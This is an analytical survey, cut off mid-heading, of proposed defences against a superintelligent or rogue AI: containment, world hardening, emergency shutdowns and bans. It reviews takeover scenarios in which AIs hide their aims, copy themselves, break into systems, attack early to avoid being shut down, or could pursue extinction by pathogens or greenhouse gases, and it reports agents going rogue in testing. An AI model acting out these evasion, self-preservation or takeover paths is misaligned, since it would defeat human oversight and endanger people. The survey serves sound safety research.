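# Defending humanity against artificial superintelligence: the proposed strategies and why many authors find them weak

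## What it means to defend against a superintelligence

Defence against artificial superintelligence means protecting people from an AI far more capable than they are, if that AI turns hostile or slips out of their control. Proposals include sealing the AI inside the computers that run it, securing power grids and weapons against its attacks, setting obedient AIs to guard against disobedient ones, and shutting down the global internet once the AI has escaped. Some authors would rather deter such an AI or bargain with it, and others would stop anyone from building it. Nobody has yet built a superintelligence, so nobody has tried any of these defences against one, and much of the writing on the subject argues that particular defences would fail. Advocates also make modest claims. For example, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, a summary of their report for the American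 think tank RAND, Vermeer and Heitzenrater concede that perfect containment may never exist, and hope for safeguards that might "deny, delay, and expose" what the attacker does.

### The attacker

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* gives the usual definition of a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". An artificial superintelligence (ASI) is an AI that meets this definition. Its breadth worries defenders. A chess program far exceeds every human player but threatens nobody, whereas an ASI would also outperform people at hacking, persuasion, weapons research and planning, leaving them no obvious field in which to keep an advantage. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly refers to the stage below ASI, an AI that performs at or above the human level across a wide variety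 of domains, including unfamiliar ones.

A rogue AI is one that acts outside human control in ways its developers and users did not intend. It need not be superintelligent or attempt a takeover. In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing went rogue without taking over when they found a way to communicate with one another, reached the internet and spent days breaking into the servers of another company, Hugging Face. Some months earlier, Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025) had warned in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a preprint from Los Alamos National Laboratory, that a powerful rogue AI would be a new class of threat actor. They point out that defence planning deals with states and groups of humans, whereas a self-directed AI would have different motives, would act with the speed and reach of software, and might be impossible to deter.

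A takeover happens when an AI, or a group of people using one, gains power that the rest of humanity can no longer contest. *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World* (Barten and Martin, 2025) defines a takeover as irreversible, so people could stop the AI before it happens but not afterwards. The paper considers attacks by a takeover-level AI, meaning one capable enough to attempt a takeover with a real chance of success, whether or not it is superintelligent.

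They also say, though they give the point too little weight, that good defences could delay the point at which AI is able to take over, or prevent it from ever arriving. If so, how intelligent a "takeover-level" AI must be depends on the state of the world's software, vaccines and armies, and an AI that could overthrow a careless civilisation might fail against a careful one. Defending then means raising the level of ability that a takeover requires. Most of the disagreement in this literature is about whether anyone can raise it as fast as AI improves.

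### Defence and alignment

Defending against an AI means limiting what it can do, whatever it wants. Alignment researchers instead try to shape what it wants. Their more modest goal is an intent-aligned AI, one that reliably tries to do what the people in charge of it want. Bostrom made nearly the same distinction in 2014, between "capability control" and "motivation selection".

For years most authors put alignment first. Bostrom had explained why in an earlier paper, *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which argued that a superintelligence "may become unstoppably powerful", so it is crucial to give it human-friendly motivations. If no defence can hold, people can only try to shape what the AI wants. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2014), the fullest early survey, has the same priorities. For the medium term it recommends, among other things,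 regulation, confinement and "oracle" AIs that only answer questions. Its long-term recommendations leave out confinement, and its two favourites both concern the AI's internal design. These are value learning, in which the AI learns what humans care about, and human-like architectures.

Defence is needed because aligning one AI does nothing about the next one. Sotala and Yampolskiy say this is often forgotten, and that any proposal needs a mechanism that makes nearly all AGIs either safe or unable to do considerable harm. Intent alignment also does not change what an AI's owner wants. Barten and Martin expect that some owners will want their AI to take over, perhaps because they believe it would run the world better, or because they fear that a rival will get there first. An AI that perfectly obeys such an owner is intent-aligned but dangerous to everyone else. Open models are a third difficulty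 because anyone who has a copy of a capable model can remove its training in good behaviour, as Otto Barten notes in *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*. A defence that works at the point of harm would work against every copy.

Some authors go further and hold that control is enough without alignment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take roughly this view. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from the AI Futures Project, lists it among six of their theses that the project rejects. The disagreement is partly about how capable AI will become, since the reply also disputes their claims that AI progress has strict speed limits and that superintelligence is close to a meaningless idea. Someone who expects only moderately capable AIs can reasonably expect to control them.

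Defence can also depend on alignment. A defender who uses powerful AI as a guard needs that AI to be intent-aligned, so this defence can begin only after somebody has solved alignment for at least one system, even though defence was meant as a backup in case alignment failed.

### Where a defence can act

According to Barten, people could contain an ASI either at the source or when it tries to do harm. A defence can also act before the AI exists or after it has escaped, which makes four points in all.

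- **Before anyone builds the AI.** Laws, treaties and limits on computing hardware belong here. So does Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed deterrence regime in which states sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The opponents at this stage are human governments and companies.
- **Where the AI runs.** Containment keeps an AI from affecting the world except through approved channels, such as a text screen that a guard reads.
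- **Where the AI would do harm.** World hardening makes infrastructure, weapons and institutions so secure that an attack fails on arrival. Aligned AIs could help to build these protections and to operate them.
- **After the AI has spread.** What remains is emergency action against copies on many machines at once. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three such options: a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, a global internet shutdown and specialised "tool" AIs.

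Strategies further down this list face a more dangerous AI but protect against more of the people who might build or use one. Treaties never have to outwit a superintelligence, while emergency measures have to beat one that already has copies of itself around the globe. Containment protects only against developers who use it, but a hardened world would be protected against a careless company, a hostile state and a lone user of an open model. Barten thinks this breadth is the main attraction of hardening, and it gives him some hope for the strategy despite his many doubts. Deterring the AI or making a deal with it doesn't fit any single row, because these strategies act on its choices at whatever point it makes them. They need something that the AI values and that people can credibly offer or withhold.

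Earlier authors classify the proposals differently. Sotala and Yampolskiy divide them into societal proposals, external constraints on an AI's behaviour, and internal design, which is mostly alignment. Barten and Martin classify measures by whether they act before or after deployment, and by whether they need no AI, AI below takeover level, or takeover-level AI. The second distinction is useful for any proposal, because only people who already have a takeover-level AI they can trust can use measures of the last kind. Barten and Martin define deployment unusually, as the first moment at which an unaligned or hostile model tries to achieve some goal, so a model that attacks from inside the laboratory has been "deployed" even if no customer ever used it.

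A threat model describes what an attacker can do, wants and knows, and a defence can only be judged against a threat model. The offence-defence balance describes whether attacking or defending is easier at a given level of technology and resources. Barten and Martin think offence has often had the advantage historically, because the defender must secure many weak points and the attacker needs only one. The standard answer is defence in depth, or the "Swiss cheese" model, which uses several imperfect layers, each covering holes in the others, so that an attack succeeds only if it gets through all of them.

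### Two ways an attack could go

Barten and Martin admit that there is no agreement on how an AI takeover would happen and no precedent to study. They offer two scenarios, which differ mainly in how patient the attacker is and how capable it needs to be.

In the slow scenario, companies and perhaps governments and armies adopt a capable AI and come to depend on it. The AI conceals its aims, and people have no reliable way to audit a complex system for hidden goals. It uses its position to gain control of physical resources, for instance by directing the construction of automated factories. Once entrenched, it launches a single coordinated attack, which might combine tailored biological agents or large robotic forces with the removal of human military command. Barten and Martin trace the idea to alignment researcher Paul Christiano's earlier essay *What failure looks like*.

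They also work through an invented case in which LogiCore-7, a logistics AI, passes every alignment test its makers have and then starts to pursue control over its own network. It hides spare copies of itself in neighbouring systems as "fault tolerance" and breaks into the industrial controllers of partner warehouses in the name of efficiency. It is caught because it sends encrypted traffic to machines it has no reason to contact and uses more computing power for self-replication than a logistics program should need. Human operators then cut it off and shut it down. The story shows clearly enough how layers of defence could cover for each other, but it is weak evidence because the authors decided what the AI would overlook, and a mature superintelligence might know what its traffic looked like from outside.

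The other scenario is an early attack, which Barten and Martin call a "blitz". They label it "pre-deployment", meaning before release, which differs from their own definition of the term. This attacker is superhuman at some things, such as hacking or speed, but only about as good as a human at long-term planning. The danger comes from its abilities rather than any position society has given it, and begins inside the laboratory, during development or shortly afterwards. After escaping, the AI might attack power, finance and communications networks, sabotage physical facilities such as nuclear reactors, direct the synthesis of known pathogens, and blackmail people on a large scale. Its immediate aim would be to create chaos in which it could survive and gather resources, partly by paying or coercing humans to build robots for it.

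Barten and Martin give three reasons why an AI might act against people early and clumsily, even though a cunning AI that wanted to take over would be expected to wait until it was sure to win. First, it may expect its developers to shut it down or delete it, so that even an attempt unlikely to succeed is better than certain defeat. They quote the philosopher Toby Ord, who says a model expecting replacement within months may have to "go rogue as soon as it has any chance of beating us". Second, it may pursue a smaller misaligned goal, short of world power. Third, it may be overconfident.

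Let *p* be the AI's chance of winning if it attacks now, *q* its chance if it waits until it is stronger, and *s* the chance that it lasts that long with its goals intact. If it cares only about winning, it should attack now whenever *p* > *s* × *q*. For example, an AI with a 5% chance of winning today and an 80% chance in two years should attack today if its chance of lasting two years is below about 6%. On this account, developers who replace their models often keep *s* low and so make early attacks more likely. That could help the defenders, because people would probably survive an attack with a 5% chance of success and learn a good deal from it. But the calculation assumes that the AI gets no help from a successor. If it expects the next model to share its goals, it loses little by being replaced and has less reason to attack early.

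The forum post *Non-technical strategies for confronting a human-level AI* describes a hypothetical model, "LLM-X", that judges it too risky to design its own successor, because it would first have to solve the alignment problem in secret to make sure the successor kept its goals. It flees instead, and humans face a network of rogue agents of roughly human ability. This may be the most favourable version of the problem for a defender, but it lasts only as long as alignment stays hard for the AI too.

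### Takeoff speed

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence. Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, in *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, trace the idea of a fast takeoff to the mathematician I. J. Good. In 1965, Good proposed that machines would one day be smart enough to make themselves smarter, then find further improvements and quickly surpass human intelligence. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Sotala and Yampolskiy list three possible triggers for a sudden jump: a conceptual breakthrough that lets AGIs run on far less hardware, AGIs that use fast hardware to design faster hardware, and a threshold of intelligence beyond which software improves itself rapidly.

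The economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated the pace of this change online in late 2008. Yudkowsky expected a rapid, local explosion, while Hanson expected a slower change spread across the economy. They debated again in 2011 without settling the question, and more recent authors still disagree. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes AI that can replace human researchers and so drives a century of technological progress in a decade, which still leaves years in which to act. *The Problem*, an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), allows less time. It argues that AI is unlikely to stay for long at the level of the best human scientists, and that "human-level" is a poor description because weak AIs will have a strange mix of subhuman and superhuman skills and strong ones will fall well outside the human range.

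Defenders face a different opponent depending on whether the AI attacks early or after it has matured. Turchin and Denkenberger's *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence* argues that different types of catastrophe dominate at each level of an AI's power. An early attack would rely on things that already exist, such as power grids, reactors, known pathogens and people who will take money from strangers, so a defender can list them and start work on defenses. A mature superintelligence could also use weapons based on science nobody has done yet, just as the atomic bomb depended on science that was once unknown, so no list would be complete. The LessWrong post *Space colonization and scientific discovery* gives an extreme example, an AI that escapes into space and builds a laser with a beam wider than the Earth. A defender who dismisses this as fanciful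 has to say which physical or practical limit rules it out.

An early attacker can also lose, and its opponents can learn from the attack, but learning takes time. Barten objects to RAND's safeguards partly because they call for repeated, thorough security reviews, which may take years. He considers that far too long for a fast or even medium takeoff. In the worst case, he writes, humans are medieval knights facing nuclear weapons, and limiting access to horses and swords will not help, though he does not treat that case as certain. In a comment under Barten and Martin's post, the blogger Seth Herd judged that defences of this kind apply to AGI "but not really to ASI". He called them a stopgap that buys months to years of improved safety, but thought those months might be crucial.

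Speed could help the defender too. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a well-known forecast of a fast takeoff, Vitalik Buterin, a founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argues that if the strongest AI can cover the world's fields with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same date. This is a fair reply to anyone who assumes the attacker will have vast industrial power while the defender still works at today's pace. But it requires a second AI that is close behind the first and willing to defend humanity, and a fast takeoff makes that doubtful.

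### The literature since 2008

In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), Yudkowsky reasoned that a majority of friendly AIs could protect humanity from a few unfriendly ones, provided that the first AI could not do catastrophic damage by itself. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and Sotala and Yampolskiy's survey in *Physica Scripta* both followed in 2014.

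Interest in defence itself then seems to have faded. Barten suspects that Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, in which a person playing the AI often talked a human guard into releasing it, helped persuade the young AI safety community that constraining an ASI was a dead end. The subject came back with Steven Byrnes's forum post of October 2022, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, and Buterin's essay of November 2023, *My techno-optimism*, in which he argued for speeding up defensive technologies in particular.

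Most of the rest dates from 2025. Buterin's reply to the forecast and Barten and Martin's post appeared within a week of each other in July. In October RAND published *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025), a report on four runs of an exercise in which participants played senior US security officials during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. Vermeer's paper on emergency options and the Los Alamos preprint both appeared in November. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's safeguards report, which Barten's hardening post replies to, is also from 2025.

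None of these nine works from 2022 onwards appeared in a peer-reviewed journal. Five are forum or blog posts, three are think-tank papers and one is a preprint. The group of authors is also small, with Vermeer an author of all three RAND papers and Barten of two of the posts. The 2014 survey did appear in a journal, but the journal's own copy is labelled "invited comment". Journals have published on neighbouring questions. *The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) is a systematic review of the risks of AGI as a whole, and found only sixteen articles to include. *Defending Alignment* (Svarc, 2025), a commentary in a philosophy journal, criticises *AI Survival Stories* by Cappelen and colleagues for not substantiating its claim that extremely powerful AIs will come into destructive conflict with humanity. That objection is about whether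 there will be an attacker, not how people could stop one.

Public comments partly serve as peer review after publication. Under Barten and Martin's post, Ben Pace complained that much of the text looked machine-written. Barten confirmed that they had used AI, estimated that about half the text was written without it, and said they stood behind all of it. Herd found the post long and vague for the number of ideas in it but still recommended it. He also pointed out that it had overlooked Byrnes, whom Barten and Martin then added to their reading list. Barten concluded in that exchange that people have very different pictures of how powerful AI will become and how it would attack, and that for now one should plan both for a world in which offence wins and for one in which defence does.

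## The argument that no human defence would hold

Some authors think it is pointless to plan for a world in which defence wins. Their reasoning does not depend on the details of any particular defence, so if it is sound, nobody needs to examine containment, hardening or emergency measures one by one. It has four premises:

1. A superintelligence is better than people at every task that matters in a conflict.
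2. It can use strategies and technologies that people cannot foresee.
3. It needs to succeed only once, while the defenders have to stop every attempt.
4. People who lose the contest cannot play it again.

According to this argument, any defence would eventually fail, so people survive only if nobody builds a superintelligence or if it does not want to harm them. Authors stress different premises. According to Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, Bostrom's 2014 book suggests that a superintelligence might be as far above people as people are above beetles, and would foresee and evade every defence they devised. The campaign group PauseAI, in *Offense / Defense balance in AI safety*, puts more weight on unknown technologies and on the attacker needing only one opening. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares made the argument's conclusion the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone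 Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A survey respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* cites the book for a scenario in which a rogue AI quickly causes extinction, and thinks people could also lose their power gradually.

Some people who think an ASI can be controlled also expect defences against it to fail. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) sorts expert opinion into three camps. The "extinction doctrine" holds that people will lose control of an ASI and be unable to regain it. The "dominance doctrine" holds that the first state or company to build an ASI will keep control of it and can then easily neutralise everyone else's defences. The "replacement doctrine" holds that AI will do much of the work that people do now but give nobody the means to prevail over all others.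 The first two camps disagree about whether the ASI would obey its owner, but they agree that its opponents could not stop it.

### Ability and surprise

The first premise is nearly true by definition, but even a far better player cannot win from every position. A chess program cannot win with only a king, for example. A new superintelligence's starting position would depend on what its makers and the rest of the world had left within its reach.

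Sotos, a physician and retired US Air Force colonel, builds his case on this point. He separates a "central system", which does the thinking, from the "peripheral systems" through which it affects the world, such as nuclear weapons, biotechnology and words. An intelligence without peripheral systems is harmless, like a conscious patient who can neither move nor speak, but an ordinary intelligence with powerful ones can be catastrophic. Stalin was not superintelligent, but he commanded a Soviet security apparatus that killed a million people in two years without a war, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Sotos concludes that defenders should assume the worst about the intelligence and limit the damage that anyone could do with the peripheral systems.

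Sotos calls it a dangerous mistake to think that a superintelligence makes defensive work hopeless. He argues that it need not be all-seeing, or invulnerable from the moment it becomes superintelligent. He imagines a machine that reaches superintelligence within minutes and at once devises a perfect plan, which requires seven billion doses of vaccine-resistant smallpox, or a radio transmitter every thousand feet across the world. Even a superintelligence could not produce those things in minutes, and until they exist there is a "vulnerability window" in which people can still frustrate the plan. Sotos adds that snakes, with their tiny brains, kill a hundred thousand people a year. The snakes are a poor comparison, since they have never threatened humanity as a whole, but the window is a serious objection to the idea that superior planning would be enough to defeat any human defence.

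The window helps only if people know it is open. An AI that hides its aims could look useful for the whole period, and in Barten and Martin's slow scenario people build the factories for it. The window also exists only if the AI's plan requires something that does not exist yet. Sotos points out that a new superintelligence would inherit the weapons, biotechnology and badly secured networks that people already have, and would not need to invent anything if people had left these unguarded. His argument is therefore a reason to secure those systems first, but it does not show that people who have neglected them would have a window.

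An attacker with better plans might also fail where cheap countermeasures exist. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) describes the worry that a state with advanced AI could find and destroy a rival's submarines and mobile missile launchers, or build an impenetrable missile shield. It cites James Fearon's view that countermeasures could thwart such efforts and that even an ASI would struggle to overcome them. Fearon is discussing wars between states, however, and a hidden submarine does little against an AI that attacks through software or disease. Still, if he is right, there is at least one contest of great military importance that the more intelligent side does not automatically win. Rendall and colleagues remain worried because they think an ASI might be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice, and could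 escape control altogether.

The premise about unforeseen technologies is harder to test. PauseAI mentions self-replicating nanobots and small machines that influence people's brains, and argues that predicting the real inventions would take someone at least as smart as the AI. It concludes that people are at a disadvantage because they have no idea what is coming or how to defend against it. This conclusion is hasty, because people who don't know what the technologies are also don't know whether they favour attackers or defenders. People can also prepare for an outcome without knowing its cause. A town with its own well and a store of food can survive the loss of the power grid whether a hacker, a storm or an unknown weapon caused it. Some limits, such as those of physics and mathematics, would also apply to any attacker. Surprise is most damaging to defences designed for specific attacks,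 as much of today's security is.

Sotos also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add to a dangerous world. Suppose that *N* people or machines are able to end civilisation, and that each has the same chance *P* of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does it is

median years = ln 0.5 / (*N* × ln(1 − *P*))

With 3,000 molecular biologists who each have a one-in-a-million chance per year, the median is 231 years. The first superintelligence, if it had the same *P*, would matter no more than one additional biologist and would shorten the median by 28 days. With 30,000 biologists the median is 23 years, and the superintelligence would shorten it by less than seven hours.

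The result comes almost entirely from giving the superintelligence the same *P* as a biologist, an assumption the pessimists reject. Sotos also considers a far more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilisation each year, and treats it as equivalent to 50,000 biologists. He answers that 50,000 people with that ability are a nearer and more likely prospect. But if this machine is added to the original 3,000 biologists, his formula cuts the median time until civilisation ends from 231 years to about 13. The calculation is a good reason to worry about biotechnology in human hands, but it makes superintelligence unimportant only if people have already made the world about as dangerous as a superintelligence would.

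### One success against every defence

PauseAI takes from computer security the idea that an attacker needs to succeed only once, while defenders do not know in advance which vulnerability an attacker will find. Repairs are also slow, because someone has to fix the bug and publish the new version, and then every user has to install it, which can take months. In biology, a virus copies itself, while people have to manufacture and distribute a vaccine. PauseAI makes an exception for faked media, where requiring digital signatures could give defenders the advantage.

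The arithmetic looks bad for defenders. A defence that stops 99% of attempts will stop a hundred independent attempts in a row only about 37% of the time. But the attacker gets a hundred attempts only if it survives its failures. Let *p* be the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and *d* the chance that after a failed attempt the defenders find the AI and shut it down for good. If these chances stay the same from one attempt to the next, the AI's chance of eventually winning is

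*p* / (*p* + *d*(1 − *p*))

Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success. If the defenders never catch the AI, it is certain to win eventually. If they catch it after one failure in a hundred, it wins about half the time, and if they catch it after one failure in two, it wins about 2% of the time. So the claim that defenders must stop every attempt is right about an attacker that can fail safely, such as a criminal who guesses passwords from abroad, but much less convincing when discovery is fatal. Discovery is far more likely to be fatal to an AI that runs in a single data centre than to one with copies on thousands of machines.

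A single attempt also has stages. The AI might have to escape, stay hidden, obtain money and hardware, gain control of weapons and then hold on to power, and the defenders win if they stop it at any stage. If each of these five stages has a 70% chance of success, the whole attempt has only a 17% chance. A pessimist would reply that a superintelligence would do far better than 70%, and could quietly retry a stage that went wrong. Neither side has measurements, so the dispute depends on how large the gap in ability is.

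Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2024), in *AI Safety*, give a more careful account of why defenders fall behind. They argue that safety measures depend on fallible "bottlenecks", such as the people who write the rules and program the monitors, and that these can realistically become only so reliable. Defenders also face a "perfection barrier". Each further step towards perfect safety demands finer control, much as hitting the inner tenth of a bullseye can be more than ten times as hard as hitting the bullseye, but causing damage takes no such precision. Defenders might use AI to improve their defences, but Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne then expect "equilibrium fluctuation", in which the ability to protect and the ability to harm grow together but unevenly. A brief period in which the ability to harm is ahead may be enough for disaster.

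They also argue that safety measures can make matters worse. In their example, a rock climber who is certain to fall asks for chalk to improve her grip. The chalk would only let her climb higher before she falls, so it would be wrong to give it to her. Likewise, if an AI system is certain to fail eventually and does more damage the more powerful it is, a measure that postpones the first failure makes that failure worse. They discuss the replies that failure is not certain, that the climber could have a safety net, and that a bad fall would teach her something, and they find serious difficulties with all three.

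The argument's weak point is that it assumes failure is inevitable, so it will not persuade anyone who doubts this. In this argument, a failure is also defined as an event that directly causes at least 10,000 deaths, which would be terrible but would leave humanity alive and presumably much more alarmed. The safety net is close to what advocates of hardening want to build, since it limits the harm of a failure instead of postponing it.

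The possibility of surviving a failure also matters for the fourth premise. A takeover is by definition irreversible, so people cannot learn to prevent one by trial and error, which is a serious problem for testing any defence beforehand. But people can study smaller failures and repair what went wrong, provided that these come first and that the AI does not learn more from them than its opponents do. The four premises make a strong case against relying on any defence once a mature superintelligence has spread to many machines, but they do not show that every defence fails against every AI capable of attempting a takeover.

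### From takeover to extinction

Pessimists often expect people to lose their lives as well as their power. In May 2025 RAND published *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in which Vermeer, Lathrop and Moon asked whether an AI could kill everybody if it tried. Vermeer describes the work in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. The team's hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed. They looked for counterexamples in nuclear war, disease and climate change. They did not count the collapse of civilisation as extinction, since a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. Under a similar standard in *Extinction of the human species*, a catastrophe would have to kill virtually everyone across all inhabited environments and leave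 the rest unable to sustain themselves or reproduce.

The team found that nuclear weapons would fall short of causing human extinction. Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, it could not target everyone, the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs, and the fallout would not cover all usable farmland. A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, but the team judged that a combination of pathogens could probably approach 100% lethality. The AI would still have to reach the communities that cut themselves off. Ordinary global warming would leave people somewhere to live, if only near the poles, but a few hundred megatons of far more potent greenhouse gases would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. That is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, though the AI would have to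 arrange the production of these gases without international monitors stopping it.

The team therefore could not rule out two of the three methods, a less reassuring result than its starting hypothesis. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but not impossible. The team thinks an AI would fail unless it adopted extinction as a goal, gained control of the physical systems that create the threat, persuaded people to help while hiding what it was doing, and kept going after human society had collapsed. Vermeer still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its likely benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He prefers measures that would help anyway, including fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the chemicals and better pandemic surveillance.

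The Existential Risk Observatory's reply, *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would keep to three methods that humans had thought of. It also argues that conquerors seldom kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in 1940 after the bombing of Rotterdam killed 1,150 people, so about 0.01% of the population had to die for the Dutch to lose control. An AI that gained power this way could cause extinction later, by any means and over any length of time. It could also hire people for tasks that RAND expected to require capable robots. A commenter complained that this changed the question under debate and asked for a concrete strategy. The answer was that a ruler can order one part of a population to kill another, and that an AI in control would have billions of years to carry out its plans.

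The point about time is a good one, because RAND's requirement that the AI manage without humans is hard to meet during a war but much easier for a ruler with centuries to build robots. The Dutch example is weaker. The Netherlands surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the figure of 0.01% leaves out the soldiers and aircraft that made further resistance look hopeless. An AI would need comparable force for a small massacre to have the same effect. The reply also concedes that all this is speculative and depends on which scenarios a reader finds plausible. But if it is right that the takeover would come first, defenders cannot rely on the difficulty of killing everyone. They have to prevent the takeover, and RAND's calculations do not measure how hard that is.

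### Four routes to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne ask how humanity could survive over the next few thousand years and then object to each answer. They call an AI "extremely powerful" if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. In their sense, humanity fails to survive if it goes extinct, if its population suffers a drastic and lasting fall, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Humanity could therefore survive some takeovers, such as one that leads to an AI government but leaves people largely free in their personal lives.

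One route is a "technical plateau", in which the science proves too difficult for anyone to build such an AI. The case for it is that intelligence may not be a single quantity that can keep growing, and that larger language models may never learn to plan. Cappelen and colleagues answer that AI could improve itself once it reaches roughly human level, and that millions of merely human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons could be dangerous enough. They add that more computing power has so far improved AI predictably. Obstacles such as a shortage of training data might last for decades, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt they would last for millennia.

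Another possible defence is a "cultural plateau", a worldwide ban on AI research. This would be hard to achieve because people disagree about the danger, the commercial temptation is strong, and each party in the race gains by continuing while everyone bears the risk. The paper suggests that accidents might change people's minds. However, cars kill over a million people a year and no one has banned them, and none of the precedents the paper discusses has held a technology back for a thousand years.

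An AI that is indifferent to people would be enough for survival through alignment. It could, for example, study mathematics or leave for space. Cappelen and colleagues expect conflict anyway, because companies will train AI workers to help them beat their rivals, and almost any goal needs resources that people also want. If an indifferent AI did leave Earth, they expect laboratories to keep building AIs until they had one they could exploit. In reply to Svarc and other critics of this part of the paper, Cappelen and colleagues doubt that humanity could deter AIs vastly more powerful than itself. That reply depends on the first premise of the general argument and is only as strong as that premise.

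The last route is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable any AI that plans to destroy them. The paper repeats the objections about bottlenecks, perfection and fluctuation, and adds that developers with a perfectly controlled system would be tempted to give up a little control for a lot more power. The argument depends largely on the long period it considers. If the yearly risk of destruction were a constant 0.1%, humanity would have about a 95% chance of lasting fifty years but only about a 5% chance of lasting three thousand. An oversight system that fails by the paper's standard could still be well worth having for a few decades, especially if people used that time to find something better.

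Most of the proposed defences against a hostile AI belong under oversight, and a ban belongs under the cultural plateau. Hardening is more difficult to classify, because it might mean that an AI that would have been "extremely powerful" no longer counts as such, even though no scientific barrier or ban has stopped anyone from building it. That seems to be a fifth route, or at least a very broad reading of oversight.

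### Whether the routes fail together

Humanity perishes in this model only if every route fails. Cappelen and colleagues multiply the four chances of failure. If each route fails with probability 0.9, all four fail with probability 0.9⁴, or about 0.66. At 0.5 each the result is 0.5⁴, or about 0.06. They give invented characters different chances of success for each route:

| Character | Technical plateau | Ban | Alignment | Oversight | Chance that all fail |
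|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 6.25% |
| Believer in alignment | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 21.6% |
| Believer in a ban | 0.05 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 65.6% |

They also describe a hesitant pessimist who gives every route a chance between 0.05 and 0.25, and put the resulting risk at 24% to 81%. The lower figure should be about 32%, since 0.75⁴ is 0.316. The table shows that a person needs high confidence in at least one route, or fair confidence in several, to treat the risk as negligible. It cannot show how likely doom is, because nobody has measured any of these inputs.

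Cappelen and colleagues think their approach shifts the burden of proof onto people who expect humanity to survive. *AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a reply in the same journal, welcomes this shift. A decision-maker starts by assuming that powerful AI will destroy humanity, then looks for routes to survival. But the method overstates the danger if it omits one. Adding hardening as a fifth route with an even chance of success would halve the moderate optimist's figure to about 3%. For the pessimist, a fifth route with a one-in-ten chance of success would only reduce the figure from 66% to 59%.

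Multiplying failure rates is often a mistake when the failures are connected. The paper formally avoids this, because each number in the table is the chance that a route works given that the earlier ones have failed. A reader who judges each route separately and then multiplies is assuming independence. Suppose there is an even chance that the world is "hard", so that each route fails with probability 0.9, or "easy", so that each fails with probability 0.1. Each route then fails half the time, just as it does for the moderate optimist. But all four fail about 33% of the time, rather than the 6% that independence would imply, because in a hard world they tend to fail together.

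Cappelen and colleagues first describe the challenges to the four routes as structurally independent, but later concede that those facing alignment and oversight overlap. Both depend on fallible people, and an AI in conflict with humanity is harder to align and to monitor. Competition between companies and states makes a ban less likely and leaves less time for safety work. A very fast intelligence explosion would rule out a technical plateau and might overwhelm alignment and oversight at about the same time. The assumption that the four routes are independent is therefore implausible, and anyone who counts layers of defence without asking what could defeat several of them at once will overestimate their safety.

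Conversely, a failure of oversight could bring about a ban. Cappelen and colleagues imagine that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is frightened enough to halt the research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. Without the system, the loss of the city might have led to a ban in time. They do not argue for letting accidents happen, because preventing any one accident saves its victims and may barely change the chance of a ban. They suggest instead that safety advocates prepare to use accidents and near misses to build support for a ban. In their example, the near miss in 2030 could then help to bring about a ban before the 2040 attack.

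## Confining the AI where it is built

The oldest form of oversight that Cappelen and colleagues doubt is locking the AI into the computers where its makers built it. This requires no theory of what the AI wants. Babcock, Kramàr and Yampolskiy (2016), in *The AGI containment problem*, ask how developers could build a container for safely testing AGIs whose motives and abilities are unknown. They fear that an AGI under test might interfere with the test, copy itself onto the internet, or talk its operators into doing something dangerous. A test container is less ambitious than a permanent prison because it has to hold only until the developers have learned enough to trust the AI or delete it.

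### Boxes, rewards, weak hardware and alarms

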